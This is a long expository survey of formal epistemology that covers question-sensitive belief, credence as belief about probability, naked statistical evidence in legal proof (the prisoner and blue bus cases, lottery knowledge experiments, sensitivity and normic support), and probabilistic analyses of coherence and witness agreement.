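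Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, develops this idea that belief is weak with a model in which a belief is a best guess in answer to a question. An urn contains 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow, and someone draws one at random. If the question is what colour it is, one may believe that it is blue. If the question is whether it is blue, one should believe that it is not. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the alternatives differ.

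The model compares answers that leave the same number of possibilities open. "Blue" competes with "green", and "blue or green" competes with "green or red". An answer that skips a colour in the order of probability, such as "blue or red", does not count as a competitor. An answer dominates if it is more than t times as probable as each of its competitors, where a higher t represents a more cautious person. She believes the most specific dominant answer and whatever follows from it. If t is 1, she believes that the marble is blue, because 45 is more than 30. If t is 1.6, "blue" no longer dominates, but "blue or green" does, with 75 marbles against 45 for "green or red", so she believes that the marble is blue or green.

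In the 1,000-ticket lottery, someone who asks which ticket will win finds no dominant answer and believes only that one of them will. Someone who asks whether ticket 1 will win believes that it will not. Closure holds for any single question, because all the beliefs follow from one answer. But beliefs that answer different questions can contradict each other, as the two beliefs about the marble do. The stability theory led to a similar restriction, though it started from a much more demanding idea of belief.

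A best guess probably cannot do everything that philosophers want from belief. Someone who believes that the marble is blue on the strength of a 45 per cent chance would be unwise to rely on that belief in any important decision. Dorst accepts that there may be another attitude, which involves ruling out the alternatives or relying on a proposition in reasoning, but he denies that this attitude is belief. To that extent, the dispute is about which attitude the ordinary word "belief" names. This leaves open whether the stronger attitude also reduces to credence.

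On the belief-first view, Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived is a belief that this is 50 per cent probable, given the evidence. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) defends a view of this sort. Its best argument is that the view can handle complicated opinions. Amy might think that if the postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost her package, then it is 50 per cent likely that the package has arrived. If this is a belief about probabilities, its content can be as complicated as that of any other belief. Someone who treats credence as a separate attitude seems to need a new attitude for each such combination. The view would also easily explain probabilism, since it cannot be 75 per cent probable both that the package has arrived and that it has not. But that explanation works only if the everyday notion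 of probability obeys the axioms, and showing this may take an argument like those about bets or accuracy.

The best-known objection, which Lennertz takes from Jason Konek, involves evidence whose implications Amy has not worked out. She knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. A large prime can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so without doing the arithmetic she might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that the package has arrived. But she knows that her evidence settles the matter. (The digit is 1, because the last digits of the powers of two repeat in a cycle of four.) So she believes that the evidence makes the package's arrival either certain or impossible, without knowing which, and does not believe that it makes the arrival 50 per cent probable.

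Lennertz replies that Amy can *accept* that the probability is 50 per cent without believing it. To accept a proposition, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to let it guide one's actions in a particular context without being committed to its truth. On one version of Lennertz's reply, this acceptance is her credence. That preserves the claim that every credence is a thought about probability, but the thought is no longer always a belief, so the reply supports the belief-first view less than it seems to.

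Jackson raises a different difficulty for that view. Small children and animals act as if they were more confident of some things than of others, but it is hard to credit them with beliefs about probabilities. A dog can search first where it most expects to find food without having any concept of evidence. Against the credence-first view, she argues that full belief has roles that high credence cannot fill. Someone who believes something takes a stand on how the world is. Believing that a person did something can also be grounds for blaming him, while a high credence that he did it does not seem to be enough.

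Her argument from reasoning is probably the strongest. A traveler may have ten uncertain assumptions, for example that the train runs on Sundays and that the hotel has her booking. If she kept all ten open, she would have to weigh 1,024 combinations of truth and falsehood. If she treats them all as true, she has only one combination to consider. A credence of 0.98 in each would still leave every combination open. A defender of the credence-first view can answer that the traveler ignores small probabilities when she plans, but a disposition to ignore them looks much like the extra attitude that dualists had in mind.

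Dualists can also explain why people sometimes hesitate to act on what they believe. Suppose a man believes that a sandwich contains no nuts. He would eat it himself without checking the label, but he checks before giving it to a child with a severe allergy. On Jackson's account, he may still believe that it contains no nuts, but because the stakes are high, he should rely on his credence instead of his belief.

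Dualists must therefore say which combinations of belief and credence are rational, since it would be very strange to believe something while having almost no confidence in it. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder propose that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning unless something tells against doing so. The belief is justified if this policy strikes the best balance between keeping one's reasoning simple and acting well. Credences help determine that balance, so they affect which beliefs are justified, but no particular credence amounts to a belief.

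## The prisoners and the blue bus: when high probability does not seem enough

According to the Lockean thesis, a person should believe whatever is probable enough on her evidence, whatever kind of evidence that is. Lawyers and philosophers have described cases in which the kind of evidence does seem to matter, since most people refuse to draw a conclusion from a bare statistic although they would draw it from a witness who is no more reliable.

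### The statistic and the witness

Charles Nesson, an American law professor, published one of these cases in 1979. Twenty-five prisoners in identical uniforms are in a yard with a guard. A distant witness sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, but he cannot tell which one hid. Prosecutors charge one of the 25 with murder, with no other evidence. The probability that the defendant took part is 24/25, or 96 per cent, yet most people think the jury should acquit him. Suppose instead that a second guard recognised the defendant among the attackers, and that guards get 95 per cent of such identifications right. Convicting him on the guard's word would carry a slightly higher risk of punishing an innocent man, but many people would find it more acceptable.

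The best-known civil case, which the law professor Laurence Tribe discussed in 1971, concerns a bus. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, give two versions with matching numbers. In one, a bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no eyewitness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. A civil plaintiff normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than false. Courts readily accept the eyewitness testimony, but they typically refuse to hold the company liable on its market share alone.

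A similar case arose in Massachusetts in February 1941, when an oncoming bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car and did not stop. Only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street, so the bus was probably one of theirs. She lost her lawsuit, and in 1945 the state's highest court upheld the decision. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, treats the case as a clear counterexample to the textbook standard of proof. Courts have not been entirely consistent, however. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

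The same contrast appears outside the courtroom. John Hawthorne's book *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) is about cases like the following. A woman holds one of a million lottery tickets. The draw has taken place and her ticket has lost, but she has not heard the result. Most philosophers deny that she knows she has lost. Another woman had one chance in 1,000 of winning a different lottery, and she reads in the newspaper that other numbers won. Suppose that when her numbers win, the paper prints the wrong ones one time in 1,000. The probability that she has won is then also about one in a million, yet she seems to know that she has lost.

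A probability threshold cannot separate these cases, because the statistic meets any threshold that the witness or the newspaper meets. If the threshold is raised, a larger example can meet it, as in the lottery paradox, such as a yard in which 999 of 1,000 prisoners took part.

One response is to deny that the probabilities are equal. On Timothy Williamson's theory, a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. If an honest witness tells her that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus company, she may come to know this, and then it has probability 1 on her evidence. Smith thinks this response fails for trials, where legal rules determine what counts as evidence. The court's evidence is only that the witness said so, and the witness could still have been wrong.

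### What ordinary people think

*Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* (Turri 2016) describes an experiment on verdicts of this kind from the psychologist Gary Wells's 1992 work. Mock jurors read that a bus had killed a woman's dog. One group learned that 80 per cent of the buses in town belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Another learned that a weigh station attendant had logged the bus as blue shortly before the accident, and that 80 per cent of such entries were correct. Both groups put the probability that a Blue Bus bus killed the dog at about 80 per cent. But the first group tended to say that the jury should not hold the company liable, while the second tended to say that it should.

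Wells found the same reluctance among judges, and the philosopher Lewis Ross cites the result as evidence that people other than philosophers share the verdict. The result also suggests that people are unlikely to be refusing because they miscalculate. It does not show that they are right to refuse. It also does not quite prove that their confidence was equal, because people can repeat a story's figure of 80 per cent without fully trusting it.

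Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, proposed that what they called the Wells effect occurs because jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant did not do it. An earlier study, by Edward Wright and colleagues in 1996, varied the strength of the statistic. When it made liability 80 per cent likely, 30 per cent of mock jurors found against the defendant, and when it made liability 99.9 per cent likely, 63 per cent did. So most people may be willing to rely on bare statistics, but demand a higher probability from them than from a witness.

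Philosophers had long assumed that ordinary people share their verdict about lotteries. Turri and Friedman (2013), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, tested this assumption in five online experiments. In one, 45 Americans read about a shopper who turns down a lottery ticket because she thinks it is a loser, and she turns out to be right. Only 9 per cent said she knew it was a loser, but 80 per cent said she was justified in believing it.

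In another experiment, 143 people read one of three stories about a woman with a lottery ticket. 20 per cent said she knew she had lost when she relied on odds of one in ten million, compared with 80 per cent when she relied on a news report. In the third story, she watched the news and recalled that newscasters misreport the winning number once in ten million times. 66 per cent said she knew, although 90 per cent accepted that there was some chance she was wrong. This counts against the simple explanation that people deny knowledge whenever they notice a chance of error.

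In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, Friedman and Turri tested cases other than lotteries. They asked participants whether a person in a story "knows" something or "only believes" it, and varied the person's grounds for the belief. The last three rows come from one experiment with 365 participants.

| Statistical or general grounds | Comparison | Participants | "Knows", general grounds | "Knows", comparison |
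|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that a dancing bear is real | A careful look at the bear | 67 | 42% | 74% |
| A list of soil types in the region | A test of one's own soil | 113 | 27% | 48% |
| A book on spider plants | A test of one's own plant | 126 | 49% | 68% |
| Research on French berets | A test of one's own beret | 124 | 42% | 61% |
| Facts about very similar bowls | Experts' finding about this bowl | 115 | 52% | 46% |

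In the four lower rows, the probability was the same on both sides. People were more willing to credit someone with knowledge based on information about the particular item than on information about its group, except in the case of the bowl, where the difference was too small to matter. The effect is modest, and about half of the participants credited someone with knowledge based on group statistics about plants and bowls. The near-unanimous refusals to credit knowledge come from lotteries. Turri and Friedman suspect that habit is partly responsible, since "you never know" is a stock response to lotteries and the New York lottery used it as a slogan. They found that 63 per cent of participants said a woman knew that the serial number on a banknote was not Barack Obama's phone number, while 50 per cent said she knew that it was not the winning lottery number.

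Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, replicated the main lottery result with 437 valid participants in two surveys. Only 19 per cent of answers credited the ticket holder with knowledge, while 90 per cent called his belief justified. When they enlarged the lottery so that the chance of winning fell from one in 10,000 to one in 10^80, the share who granted knowledge rose only from 14 to 17 per cent, but the share who granted justification rose from 82 to 97 per cent.

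One result has varied between studies. If a story says that the mafia has rigged the lottery, so that the ticket holder has almost no chance of winning, she can cite a cause as well as the odds. This detail raised attributions of knowledge from 14 to 35 per cent in one of Friedman and Turri's experiments and from about 16 to 24 per cent in the later surveys, but it did not raise them in Turri and Friedman's earlier study.

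Turri then tried to turn a lottery statistic into information about a particular ticket. He asked 209 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a woman knew that her ticket was a loser. The average was 3.2 if she had learned that 99 per cent of all tickets lose, and 4.6 if a statistical analysis showed that her own numbers were 99 per cent likely to lose. Both groups put the probability that the ticket was a loser at about 98 per cent. But nobody can analyse a ticket's numbers this way in a fair lottery, so the second story may have suggested that she had special information. Participants who read it were also more inclined to agree that the ticket really was a loser.

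All these lottery studies used very short stories and online workers who earned 25 to 50 cents, and what people think about knowledge does not settle what knowledge is. Still, the results matter to the dispute because philosophers appeal to common opinion. Common opinion is against identifying knowledge with high probability, but it fits quite well with the idea that high probability *justifies* belief. People's judgements about justification even follow the odds. A true belief that a ticket will lose is then like the beliefs in Gettier's cases, in that it is justified but most people do not count it as knowledge. The trials are harder for the probabilist, because people also object to the verdict.

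### What the statistic might lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the statistical evidence in these cases lacks a causal link to the fact it is meant to prove. If the witness saw a Blue Bus bus, the bus's ownership helped cause her testimony. The company's market share did not result from the accident and did not make this bus theirs. Likewise, the defendant's guilt does not explain the prosecutor's head count, which would have been the same if any other 24 men had been guilty.

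Thomson's account has trouble with mistaken witnesses. Suppose that the bus belonged to another company and the witness imagined the Blue Bus logo. Then the ownership of the bus cannot have caused her testimony in the way Thomson requires. But if nobody gave the court a reason to doubt her, its verdict would be mistaken but not improper. *Just Probabilities* (Lee-Stronach 2023) combines Thomson's idea with formal methods of causal inference to argue that standards of proof are thresholds of probability, but that working out the relevant probabilities takes more than statistics.

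Enoch and colleagues propose *sensitivity*. A person's belief is sensitive if she would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the paper would probably have printed her numbers and she would not have thought that she had lost. The woman who relies on the odds would still have thought that she had lost, because the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if the defendant in the prison case had been the man in the shed, 24 of the 25 prisoners would still have killed the guard, and a jury that relied on this figure would still have convicted him.

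Smith objects that sensitivity is the wrong test of whether evidence can support a verdict. Suppose the witness did see a Blue Bus bus, but has a secret grudge against the company and would have blamed it anyway. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that knows nothing of the grudge may rely on it. Now suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one has paid. The police catch Joe with one of the televisions and know nothing else about him. In fact, he stole it on impulse when he noticed the looting. Otherwise he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive to his guilt, but it still seems wrong to convict him on the basis that 99 of the 100 people were thieves.

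Joe's case also shows why sensitivity would be hard to use as a standard of proof. The evidence may be sensitive if he is a thief but is not if he is the one customer who paid, so the jury would need to know whether he was guilty before it could apply the test. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, maintain that a clarified version of their account can deal with the counterexamples. They also doubt the value of safety, a rival condition that the legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers. Safety requires, roughly, that the belief could not easily have been false.

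Smith's own proposal is *normic support*. Evidence E normically supports a proposition P if E being true and P false would need more explanation than both being true. If the witness is wrong about the bus, something must explain the error, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. But if the market share points to the wrong company, no special explanation is needed, because some of the buses belong to other companies and this was one of them. Similarly, someone had to be the prisoner in the shed or the customer who paid, and that could simply have been the defendant. Unlike sensitivity, normic support depends only on the evidence in front of the court, so the witness's secret grudge makes no difference.

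Normic support also obeys conjunction closure. If a mistake about A would need a special explanation and so would a mistake about B, then so would a mistake about A-and-B, because being wrong about the conjunction means being wrong about at least one of them. The lottery paradox does not arise, since the odds do not normically support the belief that a particular ticket will lose. But the preface writer seems to have normic support for each of her 200 claims, and therefore for the conclusion that her book is free of errors, even though the probability of that is only 13 per cent.

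Enoch and colleagues object that it is no clearer which mistakes call for an explanation than which evidence justifies belief. The theory also conflicts with common opinion about lotteries, since it implies that a person is not justified in believing, on the odds alone, that her ticket has lost. Some philosophers have suspected that people who disagree are confusing "the ticket has lost" with "the ticket has very probably lost". Smith and his co-authors tested this by asking some participants about the probable version first, so that they would notice the difference. The change had no detectable effect. Of these participants, 88 per cent said the belief that the ticket had lost was justified, compared with 90 per cent of the others.

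DNA evidence may be another problem. Suppose the only evidence against a man is that his DNA matches a sample from the crime scene, and one person in a billion has this profile. If he is innocent, the match is a coincidence, much like a lottery win, and does not obviously need further explanation. Smith allows that his standard may require changes to legal practice, but many people would be reluctant to give up convictions of this kind. Sensitivity handles the case more easily, because if the man had not left the sample, it would almost certainly not have matched him.

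The American philosopher Sarah Moss argues that credences can amount to knowledge, much as full beliefs can. A juror in a civil trial must then know that the bus *probably* belonged to the Blue Bus Company, though not that it did. On Moss's view, a statistic may fail to give her this knowledge, because she cannot rule out that the defendant is an exception to it.

Lotteries make this look doubtful. The ticket holder surely can know from the odds that her ticket has very probably lost, and 94 per cent of the answers in the 2018 surveys said that such a belief was justified. So Moss needs to explain why the juror cannot know in the same way, from the market share, that the bus was probably a Blue Bus bus. Part of her answer is that people who judge someone morally ought to keep in mind that he may be an exception. This is plausible for the prisoner, who faces punishment for what other men did,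 but less so for a bus company. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* develops Moss's idea by requiring that the accuracy of a person's credences come from her skill. But using a sound statistic correctly seems to be a skill, so this condition alone would not rule out knowledge based on the market share.

### The case for probability

Legal probabilism uses probability theory to analyse evidence and decisions in trials. It remains a minority view among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Hedden and Colyvan's *Legal Probabilism* (2019) gives a qualified defence of the thesis that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Probabilists can explain much of the reluctance to use bare statistics without adding a further condition for proof.

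People may doubt that the number applies to the case. A company might own 70 per cent of the buses in a city, 30 per cent of those on a particular street, and none of those that run after midnight. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. Enoch and colleagues set it aside because it affects witnesses too, since someone who is right 70 per cent of the time may do much worse in the rain. That is reasonable for a thought experiment, but a real juror may have better reason to trust a cross-examined witness than a percentage that could be quite different for another street.

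People may also suspect that evidence is missing. Schedules and dents could help show which bus was involved, so a plaintiff who offers only a market share has either not looked for better evidence or found evidence that was unfavorable to her. If a court ruled for her, others would be discouraged from looking. In the prison yard case, though, we are meant to assume that there is no more evidence to find.

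Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, argues that whether a bare statistic is weak evidence is a question within probability theory. The answer depends on whether a verdict should take account only of how probable the claim is in the end, or also of how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If a witness identifies the company correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever company it is, she is four times as likely to say "Blue Bus" when the bus belonged to that company as when it did not. The market share is the same either way, so it sets the starting probability but does not help distinguish the two possibilities.

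Market share still matters when there is a witness. Suppose the Blue Bus Company owns 80 per cent of the buses, a rival called Red Bus owns the rest, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the bus was red. The probability that the bus was blue and she was wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the same as the probability that it was red and she was right (0.2 × 0.8). A juror who conditionalizes on her testimony should therefore think the bus equally likely to be blue or red. If the juror ignored the market share, she would be 80 per cent confident that it was red. So even if a statistic should never decide a case alone, leaving it out can make jurors badly overconfident.

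A different defence concerns incentives. Enoch and colleagues imagine a stadium where only ten of 1,000 spectators have bought tickets. If the court held every spectator liable on this statistic, a spectator named John would have to pay damages whether or not he had bought a ticket, so the threat of a lawsuit would give him no reason to buy one. If the court relied on video of people climbing the fence, he would have a reason. Enoch and colleagues generalise this argument from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence, and Enoch and Fisher develop it further in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*. The argument explains why courts might require something like sensitivity even if they have no interest in knowledge for its own sake. But it cannot explain why people deny that a lottery ticket holder knows she has lost, since no one is trying to influence her behaviour.

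Probabilists also point out that refusing to use statistics has drawbacks. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, observes that the 4 per cent risk in the prison case is obvious, whereas the risk of trusting an eyewitness is hard to calculate and therefore less noticeable. He doubts that this difference can support a strong moral distinction. The philosopher David Papineau argues that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts treat statistical evidence. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an American law article, argues that such evidence alone should be enough for a conviction.

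Enoch and colleagues imagine choosing between two legal systems for one's children to live under. Courts in the first convict only when they know that the accused is guilty, or think they do, while courts in the second don't require knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism", a charge they pursue in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* This is a strong argument against accepting more wrongful convictions so that verdicts rest on knowledge. It has less force against someone who cares about how errors are distributed among people as well as how many there are.

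Suppose the Blue Bus Company caused 70 of 100 unwitnessed bus accidents. If every victim sues that company and courts go by market share, the courts get 70 cases right and 30 wrong. If they reject all the claims, they get 30 right and 70 wrong. But under the more accurate policy, the Blue Bus Company pays for every accident and its rivals pay for none, so the rivals have less reason to drive carefully. A court could instead order each company to pay part of every victim's damages, in proportion to its share of the buses. The Supreme Court of California did something similar in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy and who could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. A criminal court cannot compromise in this way, because it must either convict or acquit the prisoner.

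## Agreeing witnesses: does coherence point to truth?

A juror may distrust every witness and still find their combined evidence convincing. Suppose one dubious witness says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he owns a gun, and a third that he deposited a large sum in his bank account soon afterwards. Each report is weak evidence alone, but together they make a strong case. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, uses this example to introduce the theory that all justified belief works in a similar way.

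The coherence theory of justification, or coherentism, answers an old problem about reasons. Suppose Lucy believes that she will pass an exam because she believes that she has prepared well. She needs a reason to believe that she has prepared well, then a reason for that reason, and so on. Foundationalists hold that such chains end in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as beliefs about what one is seeing. Coherentists hold that every belief needs such support, and that a person's beliefs are justified by fitting together and supporting one another. In 1985 the American philosopher Laurence BonJour answered the objection that this is circular. He argued that justification belongs first to the whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified as part of that system, not by justification passed along a chain from one belief to the next.

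The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two standard objections to coherentism. A system of beliefs could be coherent but have nothing to do with the world, like a good novel. And for any coherent system there may be another that is just as coherent but incompatible with it. BonJour's answer relied on beliefs that come to a person without inference, such as the belief that a dog is barking. He denied that such beliefs have any credibility of their own, but argued that if many of them arise independently and agree, the only available explanation is that they are true. His coherentism therefore depended on a claim about agreement that probability theory could test.

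### Ten suspects

BonJour took his example from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 described unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Because a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, Lewis compared the chance that several would tell the same one to the chance of repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot. He assumed that each report has some credibility, however slight, before anyone compares it with the others. BonJour thought the example showed instead that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

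A simple model shows who was right. There are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is guilty, and each witness names one suspect. A witness who is wrong is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects. The witnesses do not influence one another, and they all name Smith.

Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.1, which is no better than picking at random from ten suspects. The chance that two such witnesses both name Smith is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if he is guilty, and it is also 0.01 if he is innocent. Their agreement therefore leaves the probability of his guilt at 0.1. The same is true of ten witnesses, because their all naming Smith would be very unlikely, but equally unlikely whether he is guilty or innocent.

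Now suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.2. The chance that two of them name Smith is 0.04 if he is guilty, but only about 0.008 if he is innocent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of his guilt rises to 0.36, and a third witness who names him raises it to about 0.56.

| Chance that a witness names the culprit | One witness | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
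| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |

So agreement makes testimony more credible only if the witnesses already have some credibility, and if they are worse than chance, their agreement is evidence that Smith is innocent. BonJour's claim seems plausible because in real life we are rarely certain that witnesses are guessing. A juror who heard ten of them name Smith would conclude that they knew something, but she could do so only if she had thought this possible beforehand, in which case their reports were probably not worthless to her to begin with.

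Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that two worthless witnesses who say the same thing remain worthless. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who say different things. For example, Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Both proofs assume *conditional independence*, which here means that once we know whether Robert has a gun, learning his profession or hearing Peter's report does not change how likely Helen is to say that he has one. Peter's report can still make Helen's more likely, because if we trust him a little, it raises the probability that Robert has a gun.

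A worthless report is equally likely whether what it says is true or false. If the reports are also conditionally independent, the chance of hearing both is the same whatever the facts about Robert, so hearing them gives us no reason to favour one possibility over another.

Olsson found a mistake in Lewis's theory too. Lewis wanted to justify trust in our memories by the agreement among them, and he held that we need to know only that each memory has some initial credibility, not how much. But three agreeing witnesses raise the probability of Smith's guilt to 0.13 if each names the culprit 11 per cent of the time, and to 0.99 if each does so half the time. Someone who knows only that the witnesses are better than chance cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

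### Ways around the proof

Some philosophers think that the proof misrepresents what BonJour meant. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche considers witnesses who are as likely to be lying as telling the truth. With ten suspects, each witness names the culprit half the time, as in the last row of the table. If two of them name Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 90 per cent. But one report alone raises that probability from 10 to 50 per cent, so it is far from worthless in Lewis's sense.

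Others reject conditional independence. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2013) shows that the proof does not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose each witness has a 10 per cent chance of having seen the crime. A witness who saw it names the culprit, and one who did not lies and names an innocent suspect. A single accusation is worthless, because it is right only 10 per cent of the time. But if two witnesses accuse Smith and both add that the culprit dropped a green umbrella, they almost certainly saw the crime, since two liars are very unlikely to invent the same detail. Because of the umbrella, their reports are correlated even once we know whether Smith is guilty, so they are not conditionally independent. This is close to what BonJour had in mind. The argument works, however, only because we know in advance that eyewitnesses tend to mention the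 same details and liars do not.

Huemer came to think that his proof was unfair to coherentists. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he suggests that a single witness lacks credibility if his accusation makes no difference to the probability of guilt when the other witness does not back it up. To rule out collusion, he requires only that once one witness has accused a man, the other is more likely to accuse him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Suppose a man is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the chances of each combination of testimony are as follows.

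| Who accuses him | If he is guilty | If he is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses | 30% | 10% |
| Only Helen | 30% | 30% |
| Only Peter | 30% | 30% |
| Neither | 10% | 30% |

If only one of Helen and Peter accuses the defendant, the probability of his guilt stays at 50 per cent. If both do, it rises to 75 per cent, so agreement seems to create credibility after all. But a juror who has heard Helen accuse him, and does not yet know what Peter will say, should be 60 per cent confident that he is guilty. Under Huemer's conditions, Helen's report raises the probability of guilt whatever the numbers are, because Peter may still agree. Her report therefore has some credibility in the standard sense, though all of it comes from the chance that Peter will agree. Huemer's example shows that coherentism is consistent with probability theory, but not that it is true, and he still finds it implausible.

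### When a longer story is more probable

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less probable. In their example, a detective believes several credible witnesses who say they saw a man called Dunnit commit a murder, but another credible witness says he was two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the alibi witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, but there are more of them, and adding a belief to a set can never raise the probability that everything in it is true.

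The theorem they relied on is correct, but it concerns propositions apart from any evidence. The detective believes these things because someone has reported them. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that a longer story can be more probable than a shorter one once we take the reports into account. Suppose there are three possible clues against Dunnit: he drove away from the scene at high speed, he has the right type of gun, and he deposited a large sum the next day. The probability that all three are true is 10 per cent, that only the car and the gun are true is 1 per cent, and that none is true is 89 per cent. The witnesses are independent, and each is four times as likely to report a true clue as a false one.

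Before any witness reports, the probability of the car and the gun together is 11 per cent, and the probability of all three clues is 10 per cent, as Klein and Warfield's argument requires. After witnesses report the car and the gun, the probability that both reports are true is 66 per cent. After another witness reports the deposit, the probability that all three are true is 86 per cent.

### Measuring coherence

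To say whether more coherent stories are generally more probable, one needs to know which stories are more coherent. BonJour listed several criteria, including logical consistency, the number and strength of inferential links between beliefs, and the absence of unexplained anomalies. He did not say how to combine them when they conflict. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a single number in 1999. The coherence of A and B is

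p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B)).

The ratio is 1 if A and B are independent, above 1 if each makes the other more probable, and below 1 if each makes the other less probable. Another measure divides p(A and B) by p(A or B), which gives the share of the combined possibilities on which the two reports overlap. In the case with ten suspects, the measures give these results:

| Reports | Shogenji's ratio | Overlap |
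|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses say "Steve" | 10 | 1 |
| Two witnesses say "Steve, Martin or David" | 3.3 | 1 |
| One says "Steve, Martin or David", the other "Steve, John or James" | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far the reports agree, while Shogenji's ratio is a better measure of how striking their agreement is. Neither measure fits every judgement about coherence. Suppose that all and only students like to party, that all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and that very few people are both students and in their eighties. One witness says a murder suspect is a student, another that he likes to party, a third that he is in his eighties and a fourth that he watches birds. Most people would find this story incoherent. But if 10 per cent of people are students, 5 per cent are in their eighties and one in 10,000 is both, Shogenji's ratio for the four reports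 is 4. The story therefore counts as coherent, because the links within each pair of reports outweigh the clash between the pairs.

Philosophers have proposed many other measures of coherence. Koscholke and Jekel (2017), in *Probabilistic coherence measures*, compared several of them with participants' judgements of cases from the philosophical literature. Roche's measure, which averages how probable the parts of a story make one another, matched those judgements best. But agreement with ordinary judgement does not show that coherent stories are more likely to be true, and two theorems limit how well any measure could indicate truth.

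### Two impossibility theorems

The claim at issue is limited to independent witnesses who are better than chance but not perfect, and to stories that differ only in coherence. Under these conditions, the more coherent story is supposed to be more probable once the witnesses have told it.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a simple proof that no measure can guarantee this. They compare two stories, X and Y, each made up of three claims by three equally reliable witnesses. For each story, the calculation needs only the prior probabilities that none, one, two or three of the claims are false. In the table, a good witness is ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a poor witness is twice as likely.

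| | Story X | Story Y |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: no claim false | 5% | 5% |
| Beforehand: exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Beforehand: exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| Beforehand: all three false | 55% | 5% |
| Story true, given good witnesses | 61% | 65% |
| Story true, given poor witnesses | 17% | 15% |

Good witnesses seldom make two mistakes in one story, so the main danger is a single mistake, and X is more exposed to that. Poor witnesses make two mistakes more often, and Y is more exposed to that. If a measure ranks X as at least as coherent as Y, X is still less probable than Y when the witnesses are good. If it ranks Y as at least as coherent as X, Y is still less probable than X when the witnesses are poor. Neither the witnesses nor the initial probability can explain the difference, because they are the same for both stories.

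The proof assumes that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, that it applies to sets of any size, and that any two stories can be ranked. The theorem does not hold for stories with only two claims if they are equally probable beforehand. Bovens and Hartmann think the assumption about ranking is the weakest. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* they count one story as at least as coherent as another only if, at every level of reliability, it does at least as well compared with a story on which all the witnesses agree exactly. On this account, "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" are together more coherent than three unrelated facts, but some pairs of stories have no ranking. When there is a ranking, the more coherent story is more probable, other things being equal.

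Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who say the same thing, but he assumes that nobody knows how reliable they are. Each witness either always tells the truth or picks a name at random. Suppose two witnesses name Smith. The probability of his guilt depends on the number of suspects and on the chance that a given witness is a truth-teller:

| Chance that a witness is a truth-teller | 10 suspects | 100 suspects |
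|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 60% |
| 1% | 12% | 4% |

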